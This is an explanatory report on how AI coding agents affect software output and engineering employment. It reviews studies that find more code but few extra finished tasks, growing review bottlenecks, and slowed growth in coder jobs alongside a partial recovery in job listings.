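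The other supposed difference is that one engineer can direct many agents. Osmani writes of running twenty, thirty or fifty at once, while the German billing project needed three extra people at home to work with six abroad. Agents don't need to be persuaded to stay or called late at night, which removes much of the work of managing a team. But an engineer's output doesn't grow in proportion to the number of agents. Osmani says that an unclear specification makes each agent go wrong in a slightly different way, and that one unreliable test can hold up all of them. Ayende adds that running more agents is no substitute for designing the software so that its parts depend less on each other. An engineer who takes twenty minutes to check a change properly can also check only 24 in an eight-hour day, however many agents are writing them.

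## Does faster coding lead to more software?

So far, coding agents have increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. Companies that adopted them wrote roughly a third more code but completed few extra tasks. Developers have also published more new apps, but use of new apps hasn't risen. Extra demand can replace the work that engineers lose to agents only if cheaper coding leads to more software that customers want.

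Agents have sped up the writing of code far more than the review and release that follow it.

### Code written and tasks completed

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The August version covers 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. It draws on 300 million "work events", such as code changes, task list updates and calendar meetings.

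The firms adopted AI tools at different times. Chen and Stratton compared the change in each firm's output after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted the tool or never did, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. It isolates the effect of AI only if output at these firms would otherwise have followed similar trends. Chen and Stratton find this plausible because the date of adoption depended on how long each firm spent on security checks, legal approval and trials. But a firm that expected to grow might have hurried through these steps. Raymond and Dillon's study of Copilot is less vulnerable to this problem because it relies on contract schedules that predate Copilot.

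| Change after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Tasks and projects completed | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

Chen and Stratton measured finished work using Jira, a program in which companies list their tasks. They counted the tasks ("issues") that firms marked as resolved, which happens once the code is in use, and the larger projects ("epics") that firms completed. They could rule out that coding agents raised output by more than 12%.

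Counting tasks would understate output if firms had started taking on bigger ones. To check, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

The November revision of the paper uses data up to August 2026 from 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the new results for agents: 44% more lines of code, 35.7% more pull requests and 13.7% more resolved tasks. The increase in resolved tasks has borderline statistical significance and is above the 12% that the August version had ruled out. Agents improved in the extra five months and engineers had more practice with them, but the set of firms also changed, so the difference between the versions doesn't prove that the effect is growing. In both versions, resolved tasks increased much less than lines of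 code.

Chen and Stratton also looked for an effect on jobs. They measured total employment by how many people listed the firm as their employer on LinkedIn, and engineering employment by how many workers were active in the Jellyfish data. The estimated effect of agents was close to zero on both measures. The estimate for total employment is precise enough to rule out a fall of more than 2.9%, but the estimate for engineering employment rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

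These firms could therefore have lost 10% of their engineers to agents without the study detecting it. If engineers were a fifth of a firm's staff, that would reduce total employment by 2%, which is also within the margin of error. The firms may also have cut hiring first, as Raymond and Dillon found with Copilot, in which case headcount would take longer to fall. Still, the result is evidence against the mass replacement of engineers at these firms up to March 2026.

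### Why extra code gets stuck in review

A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that people could now make a huge number of commits, but "code review was still the bottleneck". Only one senior engineer on the project could approve changes, and they reviewed the junior engineer's work about once a week, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026).

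The same problem appears on a larger scale in the November version's data. After firms adopted agents, the time from submitting a pull request to getting approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, reviews took 58.5% longer, and reviewers wrote 38.6% more comments per change.

Reviewers also requested nearly twice as many revisions per pull request as before, Pipeline Mag reports, although pull requests did not get bigger. This suggests that the code was worse when it reached reviewers. Another possible reason is that some firms tightened their approval rules after outages.

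In Chen and Stratton's model of software production, AI changes the amount and quality of the code that engineers submit, and either can create a bottleneck. For example, suppose a team's reviewers have 100 hours a week, each round of review takes an hour, and one change in four needs a second round. The reviewers can approve 80 changes a week, so if the developers write only 60, the reviewers can approve them all.

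Agents then raise the number of changes from 60 to 90, an increase of 50%. The reviewers can still approve only 80, so output rises by 33%. If the agents' code is also worse, and half of the changes need a second round of review, the reviewers can approve only 67, and output rises by 11%.

The team can respond by moving people from coding to review. According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. The net saving depends on how engineers divided their time before. If they spent four hours coding for every hour reviewing, total hours would fall by almost 10%. If they spent only two, total hours would hardly change, and the software would cost about as much to make as before.

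Firms can't simply hire more reviewers either, because a good reviewer needs to know the code. In 82.8% of the reviews in the data, the reviewer was already familiar with the code.

Review may not be the only obstacle. In its account of an earlier draft, Jellyfish suggests that many teams are limited by steps other than writing code, such as deciding what to build, testing and coordinating with other teams. Engineers may also use the time they save to write more tests or tidy up old code, which customers don't see. And some firms have kept AI away from their most important projects because mistakes there would be serious. Jellyfish sells a product for finding bottlenecks, so it has a commercial interest in such explanations, but all three could be true. They would explain why output rose so little, but not why reviews became so much slower.

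### A company that ordered twice the output

One way to clear a review queue is to have people review less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company that did this. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

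The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement itself made little difference, but developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more.

He et al. compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and estimated that using AI increased pull requests by about 46%. The rest of the doubling in pull requests came in early 2026 and affected all developers at once. Better models or automated review could have caused it, but so could something unrelated to AI. The effect of AI was therefore between a 46% increase and the full doubling.

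The developers don't seem to have raised their pull request counts by splitting work into smaller ones, which engineers can do when they know their employer is counting. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Longer hours don't explain much either, because developers were active on only about one more day a month. But the researchers had no data on which tasks the company completed, so they can't say how much the extra code achieved. Bug fixes grew faster than new features, and it is unclear whether the fixes repaired old faults or ones that AI had introduced.

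Developers who adopted AI submitted 44% more pull requests in projects created since 2022. In older projects the increase was 12%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the same is true elsewhere, engineers who maintain old systems have less to fear from agents for now.

AI tools were cheap compared with engineers. Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. For a developer earning the median US salary of $133,080, the combined cost of salary and tools per pull request would have fallen from about $520 to $270. That is a large reduction if each pull request is worth as much as before.

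Review changed the most. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, but the share that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. This is encouraging, because much more bad code should have led to more reversals. But companies revert a change when they notice a problem soon after release, so the measure misses faults that nobody has found yet and software that slowly becomes harder to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

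Unlike most of the firms in Chen and Stratton's data, the company no longer relies on people for most of its reviewing. It got its changes through, but it knows less about its own code as a result. The firms where people still do most of the reviewing kept their standards, and their review queues grew longer.

### From releases to users

Developers who work alone can release software without waiting for anyone's approval, so their output might rise more. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026, combining their public activity with Microsoft's records of which AI tools they used. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison because many who seemed not to use AI were probably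 using it privately.

Autocomplete, as in the early Copilot, raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone on an assigned task brought it to 180%. The gains shrink at each step from code to finished product:

| | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
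| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A release is a version of the software that the developer packages for others to use. One release can contain any number of new features, so a 30% rise in releases may understate the increase in output, though that rise is still far smaller than the increase to 17 times as much code.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines what AI produces with human effort. How much gets through depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output is

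Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *X* is the amount of code coming in and *H* is the human effort available to review and release it, both starting at 1. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If *H* stays the same, doubling *X* raises output by 21%, and even an infinite *X* raises it by only 26%. Output doubles with *X* only if people also do twice as much reviewing and releasing, or if AI takes over some of that work.

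Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a software download site. Since mid-2025, the number has grown sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, more mildly in Google's and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps, measured by ratings or downloads in the first three months after launch, did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

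Many of the new apps may be poor, or good ones may need longer to find an audience, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data. Either way, consumers already had plenty of apps before agents arrived, and another to-do list app is unlikely to create much demand.

App store results are weaker evidence about the software most engineers work on. They leave out programs that companies write for internal use or sell to other businesses, where a customer may have been waiting years for a particular feature. Chen and Stratton's data cover more of that work and show a small gain in finished tasks, which may be real.

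The estimates differ widely partly because the studies measured different groups. Demirer and colleagues measured people who had started using the tools, often on their own projects. Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, including engineers who rarely used the tools their employer had bought. He and colleagues studied a company where conditions were close to ideal, and they regard their estimate as an upper bound. All three find that AI increases the amount of code, but none shows that customers got much more software they wanted. He and colleagues did not try to measure this.

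### Will agents remove the review limit?

AI review tools are already common, but they have not eliminated the review backlog. Woodruff reports that 79.1% of the firms in the revised Harvard study had adopted them, but people still did most of the reviews.

In a Microsoft-affiliated study, Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24. Developers said AI made reviews faster and better, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up with pull requests than those who did not, according to Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026). The tools handled simple checks, but the number of pull requests grew, and some developers submitted code they had not read. Developers with the longest queues may have been the most eager to try AI review, so the comparison doesn't prove that it is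 useless.

He and colleagues' study of one company suggests that the limit can move quickly. Within months of the order to double output, AI was reviewing more of the company's pull requests than people were, and by the end of the study the company was approving some changes automatically. More cautious companies may wait for better evidence than a steady rate of reversals before doing the same.

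Reviewers also do more than find faults. The programmer Armin Ronacher argues that as long as machines can't be held accountable, people need to understand what machines produce. He compares software with cloth. A weaver was once responsible for a bad piece of cloth, but with textile mills the responsibility passed to the factory, which simply replaced the piece.

Human review will probably disappear first from software whose mistakes do little harm, and last longest in banks, hospitals and other places where someone is accountable for the result. If a free game crashes, its maker can have an agent fix it the same day without anyone reading the code. But a shop whose website charges customers twice has to refund them and may lose them for good. For much ordinary software, human review looks like a temporary limit.

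Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years in the November version of their paper. In the simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Woodruff worries that companies will try to reach the second figure by approving more changes automatically, which looks the same on a manager's dashboard as real improvement.

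Faster review would not necessarily be good for engineers. Review is currently the slow step, which limits how much software a company can produce but also gives engineers work. If output rose by 341.4%, the total amount of human work would fall unless each unit of software still needed at least 23% of the work it needs today (1/4.414). In the slower scenario, the threshold would be 63% (1/1.578). Customers would also have to want all of the extra software, which depends on demand elasticity.

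### Customers who build their own software

Agents may also let customers make software that they used to buy. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) defines a "software substitution frontier" as the functions that customers could build and maintain to an acceptable standard for less than the cost of buying them. A customer only has to build the functions it needs. For example, a firm that uses a professional image editor only to crop photographs and remove backgrounds could replace it with a tool that does those two things.

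The cost of building includes writing the tool, checking it, moving data into it, hosting it, maintaining it and dealing with any failures. Suppose the shoe shop pays $150 a month for a program that warns it when stock is low, or $5,400 over three years. An employee whose time costs $40 an hour could have an agent write a replacement:

| Cost over three years | |
|---|---|
| Tokens for the agent | $50 |
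| 20 hours to describe the tool, check it and move the data | $800 |
| Hosting at $10 a month | $360 |
| Two hours of upkeep a month | $2,880 |
| Total | $4,090 |

The shop saves $1,310, unless a failure costs it more than that. If upkeep takes three hours a month instead of two, the total cost rises to $5,530 and the subscription is cheaper. The price of the agent hardly matters in this example. Better agents would help the shop mainly by reducing upkeep and the risk of failure.

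Small, self-contained tools are therefore the most likely to be replaced first. Malo and colleagues found 575 open-source projects that could be alternatives to selected commercial products, but they had not confirmed that every project does the same job as the product it might replace. They also describe a suite of 12 applications that appeared in 12 days of public development, though nobody has established that these early versions are complete or reliable.

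There is some evidence that organisations are building software they would otherwise have bought. In a McKinsey survey of organisations in May and June 2026, which Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said they had skipped at least one software purchase because they could build the function with coding agents. The survey doesn't show how much money software companies lost, because respondents who skipped one purchase were counted the same as those who skipped many. The answers are also self-reported, and some of the tools may not have stayed in use.

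National spending does not yet show companies moving away from buying software. Purchased software has gained a larger share of US investment, and installations of the commercial products that Malo and colleagues tracked have grown. The effect could be too small to see, or delayed because companies often cannot cancel until a contract ends. Use of a product can fall fast once people have a substitute. Programmers asked 986 questions on the help site Stack Overflow in September 2026, 99.1% below the 2022 level. But that decline began years before ChatGPT, and leaving a free website is much easier than replacing a company's accounting system.

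Customers who build their own software increase the amount of software without necessarily increasing the number of engineers. For example, a shop's accountant who writes a program to track its stock is still counted as an accountant in employment statistics. No engineer loses work if the shop would never have paid for such a program. But if the shop cancels a subscription because it can use its own program instead, the vendor has less money to pay its engineers, though it needs almost as many of them to maintain the product for its remaining customers.

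Large organisations may need engineers to secure the tools they build and connect them to their other systems. Some engineering work would then move from software companies to their customers, the opposite of what happened when companies first contracted it out. But a software company sells the same engineering work to thousands of customers. A customer that builds its own tool has to repeat some of that work, and can afford to only if agents do most of it.

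## Has total software employment fallen since AI coding tools arrived?

US software employment has hardly fallen, if at all, but its growth has slowed considerably. The official count of software developers was about 10% higher in May 2025 than in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. The number of programmers, however, has dropped steeply. AI probably explains part of the slowdown, but growth slowed before coding agents were widely used, and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also contributed.

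### The official counts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives the latest full count by occupation, based on a survey of employers that describes May 2025. The 2024 figures below come from the same survey, as copied by the website Salary by Occupation, except the one for developers, which is calculated from a reported rise of about 2%.

| Occupation | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
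|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | about 1,655,000 | 1,687,890 | +2% |
| Testers | 199,800 | 186,740 | −7% |
| Programmers | 109,870 | 92,230 | −16% |
| Web developers | 78,860 | 70,190 | −11% |
| All four | about 2,044,000 | 2,037,050 | Less than 1% |

Developers gained about 33,000 jobs and the other three occupations lost about 39,000, so the total barely changed. Some of the losses may reflect changed job titles, which is a good reason to look at the total first.

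Headlines about collapsing employment usually refer to programmers. In *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted*, Rogelberg (2025) reported that the number of programmers in the household survey was the lowest since 1980. The decline is real, but it began after the dot-com crash, and there are now 18 developers for every programmer.

The employer survey is slow to show change. Each estimate combines six rounds of answers collected over three years, and only two of the six are new each year. If the estimate were a simple average, it would change in one year by a third of the change in employment over three years. The 16% fall would then be roughly the programmers' average yearly loss since 2022, and would be weak evidence about 2024 to 2025 in particular. The bureau uses a statistical model instead of a simple average, so this is only approximately right.

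Some of the 10% growth in developers since 2022 may have happened before ChatGPT, because the 2022 figure includes answers from as early as 2019. The latest count also provides almost no evidence about coding agents, because Anthropic released Claude Code, one of the first widely used agents, in late February 2025, less than three months before the survey's final month.

Other official figures also show modest growth. In the count that the bureau uses for its projections, which includes the self-employed, the number of developers rose by 1.4%, from 1,693,800 in 2024 (O*NET OnLine, *National Employment Trends*) to 1,717,800 in 2025. Lemire (2026) notes in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay was slightly higher.

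Miano (2026) calculated in *More H-1Bs than There Are Computer Jobs* that computer occupations as a whole gained 41,060 jobs between May 2024 and May 2025. He writes for a group that campaigns for less immigration, and he contrasts this gain with the 52,938 people who came to work in computing on H-1B visas in 2025. The comparison is misleading because the job gain is a net change. It leaves out the vacancies that open when people retire or change occupation, which far outnumber those created by growth.

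Figures for 2026 are much less precise. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs* (2026), a commentary on official payroll data, shows that the information sector lost 109,000 jobs in the year to November, or nearly 4%, and is back to its 2015 size. The information sector includes software publishers, but also film studios and telephone companies. It excludes contract software firms, which are counted in professional and business services. That sector gained 197,000 jobs in the same year, but it also includes law offices and cleaning companies, so we can infer little about software jobs from its growth.

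The wider labour market was weak too. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, although unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

Unemployment among technology workers was lower still, at 2.8% in July 2026, compared with 4.3% nationally. The 2.8% figure comes from the trade association CompTIA, as reported in *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (2026) by the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS. Employment in technology occupations fell by about 26,000 that month, but monthly changes in a household survey are often noise. After the dot-com crash, unemployment among programmers reached 6.4%. Unemployment has not risen to a similar level this time, though the rate leaves out people who have taken other work or stopped looking.

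### What the official projections expect

The bureau still expects the number of developers to grow, but it has cut its forecast twice in two years.

| Projection | Growth in developers | Developers at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2033 | 17.9% | 1,995,700 |
| 2024 to 2034 | 15.8% | 1,961,400 |
| 2025 to 2035 | 10% | 1,892,600 |

The first row is from a March 2025 article by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the second from the bureau's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026), and the third from its career guide published in August 2026. O*NET OnLine's figure for 2034 matches the second row. The latest projection ends two years later than the first but has 103,100 fewer developers. The bureau made the latest cut even though it raised its forecast for total employment growth from 3.1% to 3.5%, so a weaker outlook for the whole economy can't explain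 it.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of programmers would fall 6% from 2024 to 2034, partly because companies would use AI to automate repetitive coding. It now projects a 7.3% decline, according to WageDex, a site that republishes the tables. That looks too optimistic, because employer-survey counts of programmers have already fallen by more than twice that percentage in a single year. The bureau also expects 6% more testers by 2035, although their number has been falling.

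The Bureau of Labor Statistics generally adjusts these forecasts for new technology only when there is convincing evidence of a long-term change (*Employment Projections*, 2026), so they would probably miss a sudden drop in demand for developers. Even the projected growth of 10% over a decade is only about 1% a year, far below what the profession was used to.

### How much the growth of coding jobs has slowed

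*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) offers the most careful estimate of the slowdown. Crane and Soto, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, wanted to count everyone whose job depends on programming, whatever the job title. They used O*NET, a government database that rates from 1 to 5 how important each skill is to an occupation. They classed an occupation as "coders" if it scored at least 2.76 for programming.

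The group includes programmers, developers, database administrators and web developers, but also physicists and some statisticians. It made up 3.7% of US employment in 2022, or about 5.7 million jobs. O*NET has no programming score for software developers, and its description of their tasks hardly mentions coding. Crane and Soto included them because developers say in surveys that they write code.

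They then used the monthly household survey to compare the growth in coders' jobs before and after November 2022. They fitted a line of the form

ln e = α + β₁P + β₂t + β₃Pt

Here *e* is the number of coders, *t* is time, and *P* is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards. The coefficient β₂ is the growth rate before the release, and β₃ is the change in that rate afterwards. Coder employment grew by 4.9% a year before the release and about 1% a year afterwards, a drop of 3.9 percentage points. In industries where more than a tenth of the staff are coders, growth fell from 6.1% a year to roughly zero.

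#### Separating coders from their industries

Coders may simply have worked in industries that had a bad few years. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculated how coder employment would have changed if it had kept pace with other jobs in the same industries:

expected growth = Σ sᵢgᵢ

*sᵢ* is the share of coders who work in industry *i*, and *gᵢ* is the growth in that industry's non-coding jobs. Suppose half of all coders work for software contractors and half for banks. If the contractors cut their non-coding staff by 4% and the banks add 2%, we would expect coder employment to fall by 1%. If it falls by 4%, the other three percentage points come from something that affected coders in particular.

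This adjustment reduces the slowdown from 3.9 points a year to 3.2, so the troubles of the industries that employ coders explain only about a sixth of it. They explain more in the coder-heavy industries, where the slowdown shrinks from 6.2 points to 3.6. Jobs with little exposure to AI showed no similar slowdown in the main version of the test.

The total number of coders still grew, but without the loss of those roughly three points of growth a year, there would have been about 500,000 more coding jobs after three years. Crane and Soto warn against saying that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, because many of these people would have found work in other occupations, some of which may now involve more coding. The calculation also leaves out any jobs that AI created elsewhere by making the economy more productive.

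The result depends on who counts as a coder. Computer and information systems managers scored 2.75, just below the cut-off. When Crane and Soto made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, almost all the estimates remained negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant. Leaving out software developers made little difference, so the slowdown is not confined to them.

#### Contract software firms

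The typical coder doesn't work for a famous technology company. The largest employer of coders is computer systems design, an industry made up largely of firms that write and run software for other companies. Crane and Soto's table gives it about a third of all coders, although their text says 40%. These are the domestic contractors that grew so fast in the 1990s. Payroll data show how sharply their growth has reversed:

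| Average yearly growth in jobs | Before the pandemic | February 2020 to October 2022 | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract software firms | 3.3% | 3.9% | −1.3% |
| Software publishers | 8.8% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| All coder-heavy industries | 3.8% | 4.7% | −1.0% |
| All private employers | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Contractors may be the first to lose work when clients cut back, because a client can end a contract more easily than it can dismiss its own staff. But contractors don't account for the whole slowdown, since Crane and Soto found much the same result when they left their industry out.

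#### When the gap opened

The gap between actual and expected coder employment widened significantly only in the middle of 2024, more than a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto find this delay plausible, because managers would have waited to see how good the tools became before changing their hiring plans. The timing also means coding agents can't have started the slowdown, since few companies had them in 2024.

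The timing is less clear than it looks in the charts. Even before ChatGPT, coder employment grew about a percentage point a year more slowly than expected. A formal test for sudden changes found them in October 2017, March 2020 and June 2022, all before ChatGPT was released. Crane and Soto suspect that the test failed to separate the effects of the pandemic's end from those of AI's arrival, and that their samples are too small to settle the matter.

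Employers may also have reacted to what they expected AI to do. Hiring and firing are expensive, so a company that thinks it will need fewer coders in two years may stop hiring now, before AI has saved it any work. This would explain why job growth slowed even though Chen and Stratton measured only small gains in finished software. If AI doesn't reduce these companies' need for coders as they expected, they will have to start hiring again.

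### Interest rates, overhiring and taxes

Several other things happened to the software industry in 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March, which made it more expensive to finance companies that were not yet profitable. People went back to shops and restaurants, and advertising revenue fell at Google and Meta. A change in tax law also made software research more expensive.

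Crane and Soto's adjustment removes the effect of anything that shrinks all of an industry's jobs in proportion, but not effects that fall mainly on coders. For example, when borrowing becomes expensive, a company may cancel a new product and need fewer developers, but keep the salespeople and support staff for its existing products. Offshoring would look similar in the data, because a firm that moves its programming abroad may keep its other US staff.

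There is strong evidence that companies hired too many people. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low* (2025), software development had the biggest boom and bust in job listings of any field, and was the only field where listings more than doubled in 2022. Crane and Soto found that by 2025, total employment in the coder-heavy industries exactly matched its pre-pandemic growth trend. For those industries as a whole, the years without growth could just have cancelled out the earlier excess.

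But this explanation fits coders less well. In late 2022, the number of coders had only just caught up with its pre-pandemic trend, so there was no obvious national surplus. Overhiring could still have mattered at technology companies that had attracted coders from other employers, but it doesn't easily explain a gap that widened in 2024, two years after the boom ended.

Suppose a small software company has revenue of $1.2 million and pays its developers $1 million. Before the tax change in 2022, it could deduct all of that pay at once, so it owed tax on $200,000, or $42,000 at the federal rate of 21%. From 2022 it had to spread the deduction over five years. If it could deduct only a fifth of the pay in the first year, it owed tax on $1 million, or $210,000, which was more than the $200,000 it had left after paying its developers.

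A rule like that could well make a company hire fewer developers. But its effect should have faded, because each year the company could also deduct part of the pay from previous years. By the fifth year of steady spending, it would again deduct $1 million. Crane and Soto cite one study that found the rule reduced research spending and another, covering more firms and years, that found no fall in companies' own research. Crane and Soto also found a slowdown of 3.0 points a year in industries with few coders, where the tax rule probably mattered less.

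These explanations are strongest for 2022 and 2023. Job listings in the occupations most exposed to AI began to fall before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't have started that decline. AI is a better explanation for the period since mid-2024, when coders fell behind other workers in the same industries. No study has measured how much each cause contributed to the slowdown. Some of them would have reinforced each other, since high interest rates give a company more reason to try doing without a new developer, and AI tools make that easier.

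### Agents and job listings at listed companies

Crane and Soto's data mostly cover the years before agents. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026), Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues looked specifically for the effect of agents. They had no record of which companies used agents, so they inferred each company's exposure from its share price.

They began with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. They counted tokens as "agentic" if the model's response ended with a request to use a tool. Such tokens rose from 8.5% of OpenRouter's total in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later. They then estimated this equation for each company, using 26 weeks of data at a time:

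r = α + βF + γm + ε

Here *r* is the company's weekly share return, *F* is the week's growth in agentic tokens, and *m* is the return on the whole stock market. Shares in a company with a high *β* tend to beat the market when the use of agents grows quickly, so investors seem to expect the company to gain from agents. To check this, Borri and colleagues looked at official filings and calls with investors, and found that companies with a higher *β* were later more likely to mention AI agents in them.

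The researchers compared this exposure with 34.8 million US job listings from 1,784 publicly traded companies. Over the whole period, each additional standard deviation of exposure, a measure of how widely companies vary around the average, was associated with listings growing 2.11% less over the next six months and 3.20% less over the next nine. But a company's growth prospects could affect both its share price and its hiring, so the researchers also looked at the release of Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025, which made agents considerably more capable. Before the release, listings did not grow at a significantly different rate at more exposed companies. In the six months after it, listings grew 4.73% less for each additional standard deviation of exposure.

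For example, if a company with average exposure posted 1,000 jobs in those six months, an otherwise similar company with exposure one standard deviation higher would have posted about 953.

The fall after the release was concentrated in non-senior jobs, where it was 4.54%. Borri and colleagues found no statistically significant effect for senior jobs. Listings that expected applicants to use AI tools hardly changed, while other listings grew 5.23% less. Advertised wages did not fall, which agrees with Crane and Soto, who found no break in coders' wages in 2022.

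The study covers all occupations, so a listing for a nurse counts as much as one for a developer, and the largest effect in the test over the whole period was in the health industry. Only about a third of the tokens in a sample from the summer and autumn of 2026 were for coding. The study also counts job listings rather than jobs. A company may post fewer listings because fewer of its staff are leaving, in which case its headcount need not fall.

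The comparison also can't show what happened to the total, because it finds only that some companies posted fewer jobs relative to others. A change that affected every company equally would not appear. Start-ups and other unlisted companies are missing. The release also came two days before a federal government shutdown that lasted until mid-November, which could have distorted the result if it affected the more exposed companies differently. Still, this is better evidence about agents than a simple before-and-after comparison, because there was no difference between the more and less exposed companies before the release.

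### Layoffs that companies blamed on AI

In February 2026 Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, cut about 4,000 jobs, nearly half its staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI tools let a smaller team do more. Critics said Block had expanded too fast during the pandemic and was using AI as an excuse.

A company has good reasons to prefer Dorsey's explanation. Investors may see layoffs as weakness if the company admits that it hired too many people, but as progress if it credits AI. Other employers may avoid mentioning AI for fear of upsetting their staff. Company announcements are therefore poor evidence of whether AI is causing layoffs.

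What happens after a layoff doesn't settle its cause either. If a company keeps releasing software at the same rate with half the people, AI may be doing the work of those who left, or they may not have had enough to do. Rehiring for the same jobs would count against the AI explanation. The two explanations can both be partly true. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, interpreted the white-collar layoffs of late 2025 as a correction after the pandemic and possibly an effect of AI. Its director of economic research, Laura Ullrich, attributed the weak market for technology jobs partly to earlier overstaffing, according to CIO Dive.

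Layoffs that companies have openly blamed on AI are small compared with the slowdown in employment. Nolan (2025), in *AI-driven layoffs are shrinking the job market for recent grads*, reported just over 10,000 such job cuts across all occupations in the United States by August 2025. Even if all of them had been coding jobs, they would amount to less than 0.2% of coders. Block alone added 4,000 to the total in 2026. But if companies are adjusting mainly by hiring fewer people, as Raymond and Dillon found with Copilot, layoff announcements will miss most of the effect.

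### The recovery in job listings

US job listings for software developers have been rising again as coding agents have spread. In mid-2026, Indeed Hiring Lab reported that these listings had grown by almost 15% since Claude Code launched in February 2025, while listings for all jobs had fallen by 7%. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, an index that equals 100 in February 2020, rose from 67.4 in early December 2025 to 72.1 in May 2026, a larger increase than in the previous nine months.

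Developer listings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, while listings for all jobs had returned to about theirs. But the rise is evidence against the simplest prediction, that demand for developers would fall as agents improved. Between May 2025 and May 2026, listings generally recovered most in the occupations most exposed to AI, where they had fallen most in the preceding years.

One possible reason for the rise in listings is the scale effect. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that demand for software has grown enough for the number of developers to rise. But there is little sign so far that agents have produced much more software that customers use, so it may be too early to attribute the rise to this effect. Companies could also be hiring people to help them adopt AI, since 37% of the increase came from jobs with AI in the title. Crane and Soto estimated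 that all AI developers together accounted for less than 2% of US coders, so the leading AI companies employ too few people to explain the increase directly.

A tax change may also have helped. In July 2025 Congress again allowed companies to immediately deduct the cost of research done in the United States. If the old rule had discouraged hiring, some of the recovery would have happened without AI.

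Other rich countries show a similar pattern, though official counts are harder to compare. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the share of listings that were for developers had grown since early 2025 in most of the large economies it studied, especially English-speaking ones. Germany and France were the exceptions. This doesn't necessarily mean that those countries had more developer openings, because a share can also rise when other listings fall.

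More recent figures suggest that the recovery has slowed. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) covers more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Open engineering jobs at these companies grew by 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but by only 2.5% in the year to November 2026, when there were fewer than in March. Unlike these figures, Indeed's also include banks, shops and other employers.

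Actual hiring has not recovered. Rachitsky reports that US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, down from a peak of 239,000 in 2022, and that the number fell every year in between. He thinks companies are finding it harder to attract good engineers. They may also be leaving listings up with little intention of filling them, or waiting for an unusually good candidate.

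Hiring could fall by half even as the number of developers grew, because many hires are people moving between companies, which doesn't change the total.

The jobs companies are adding are also mostly for experienced people. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in US developer listings between May 2025 and May 2026.

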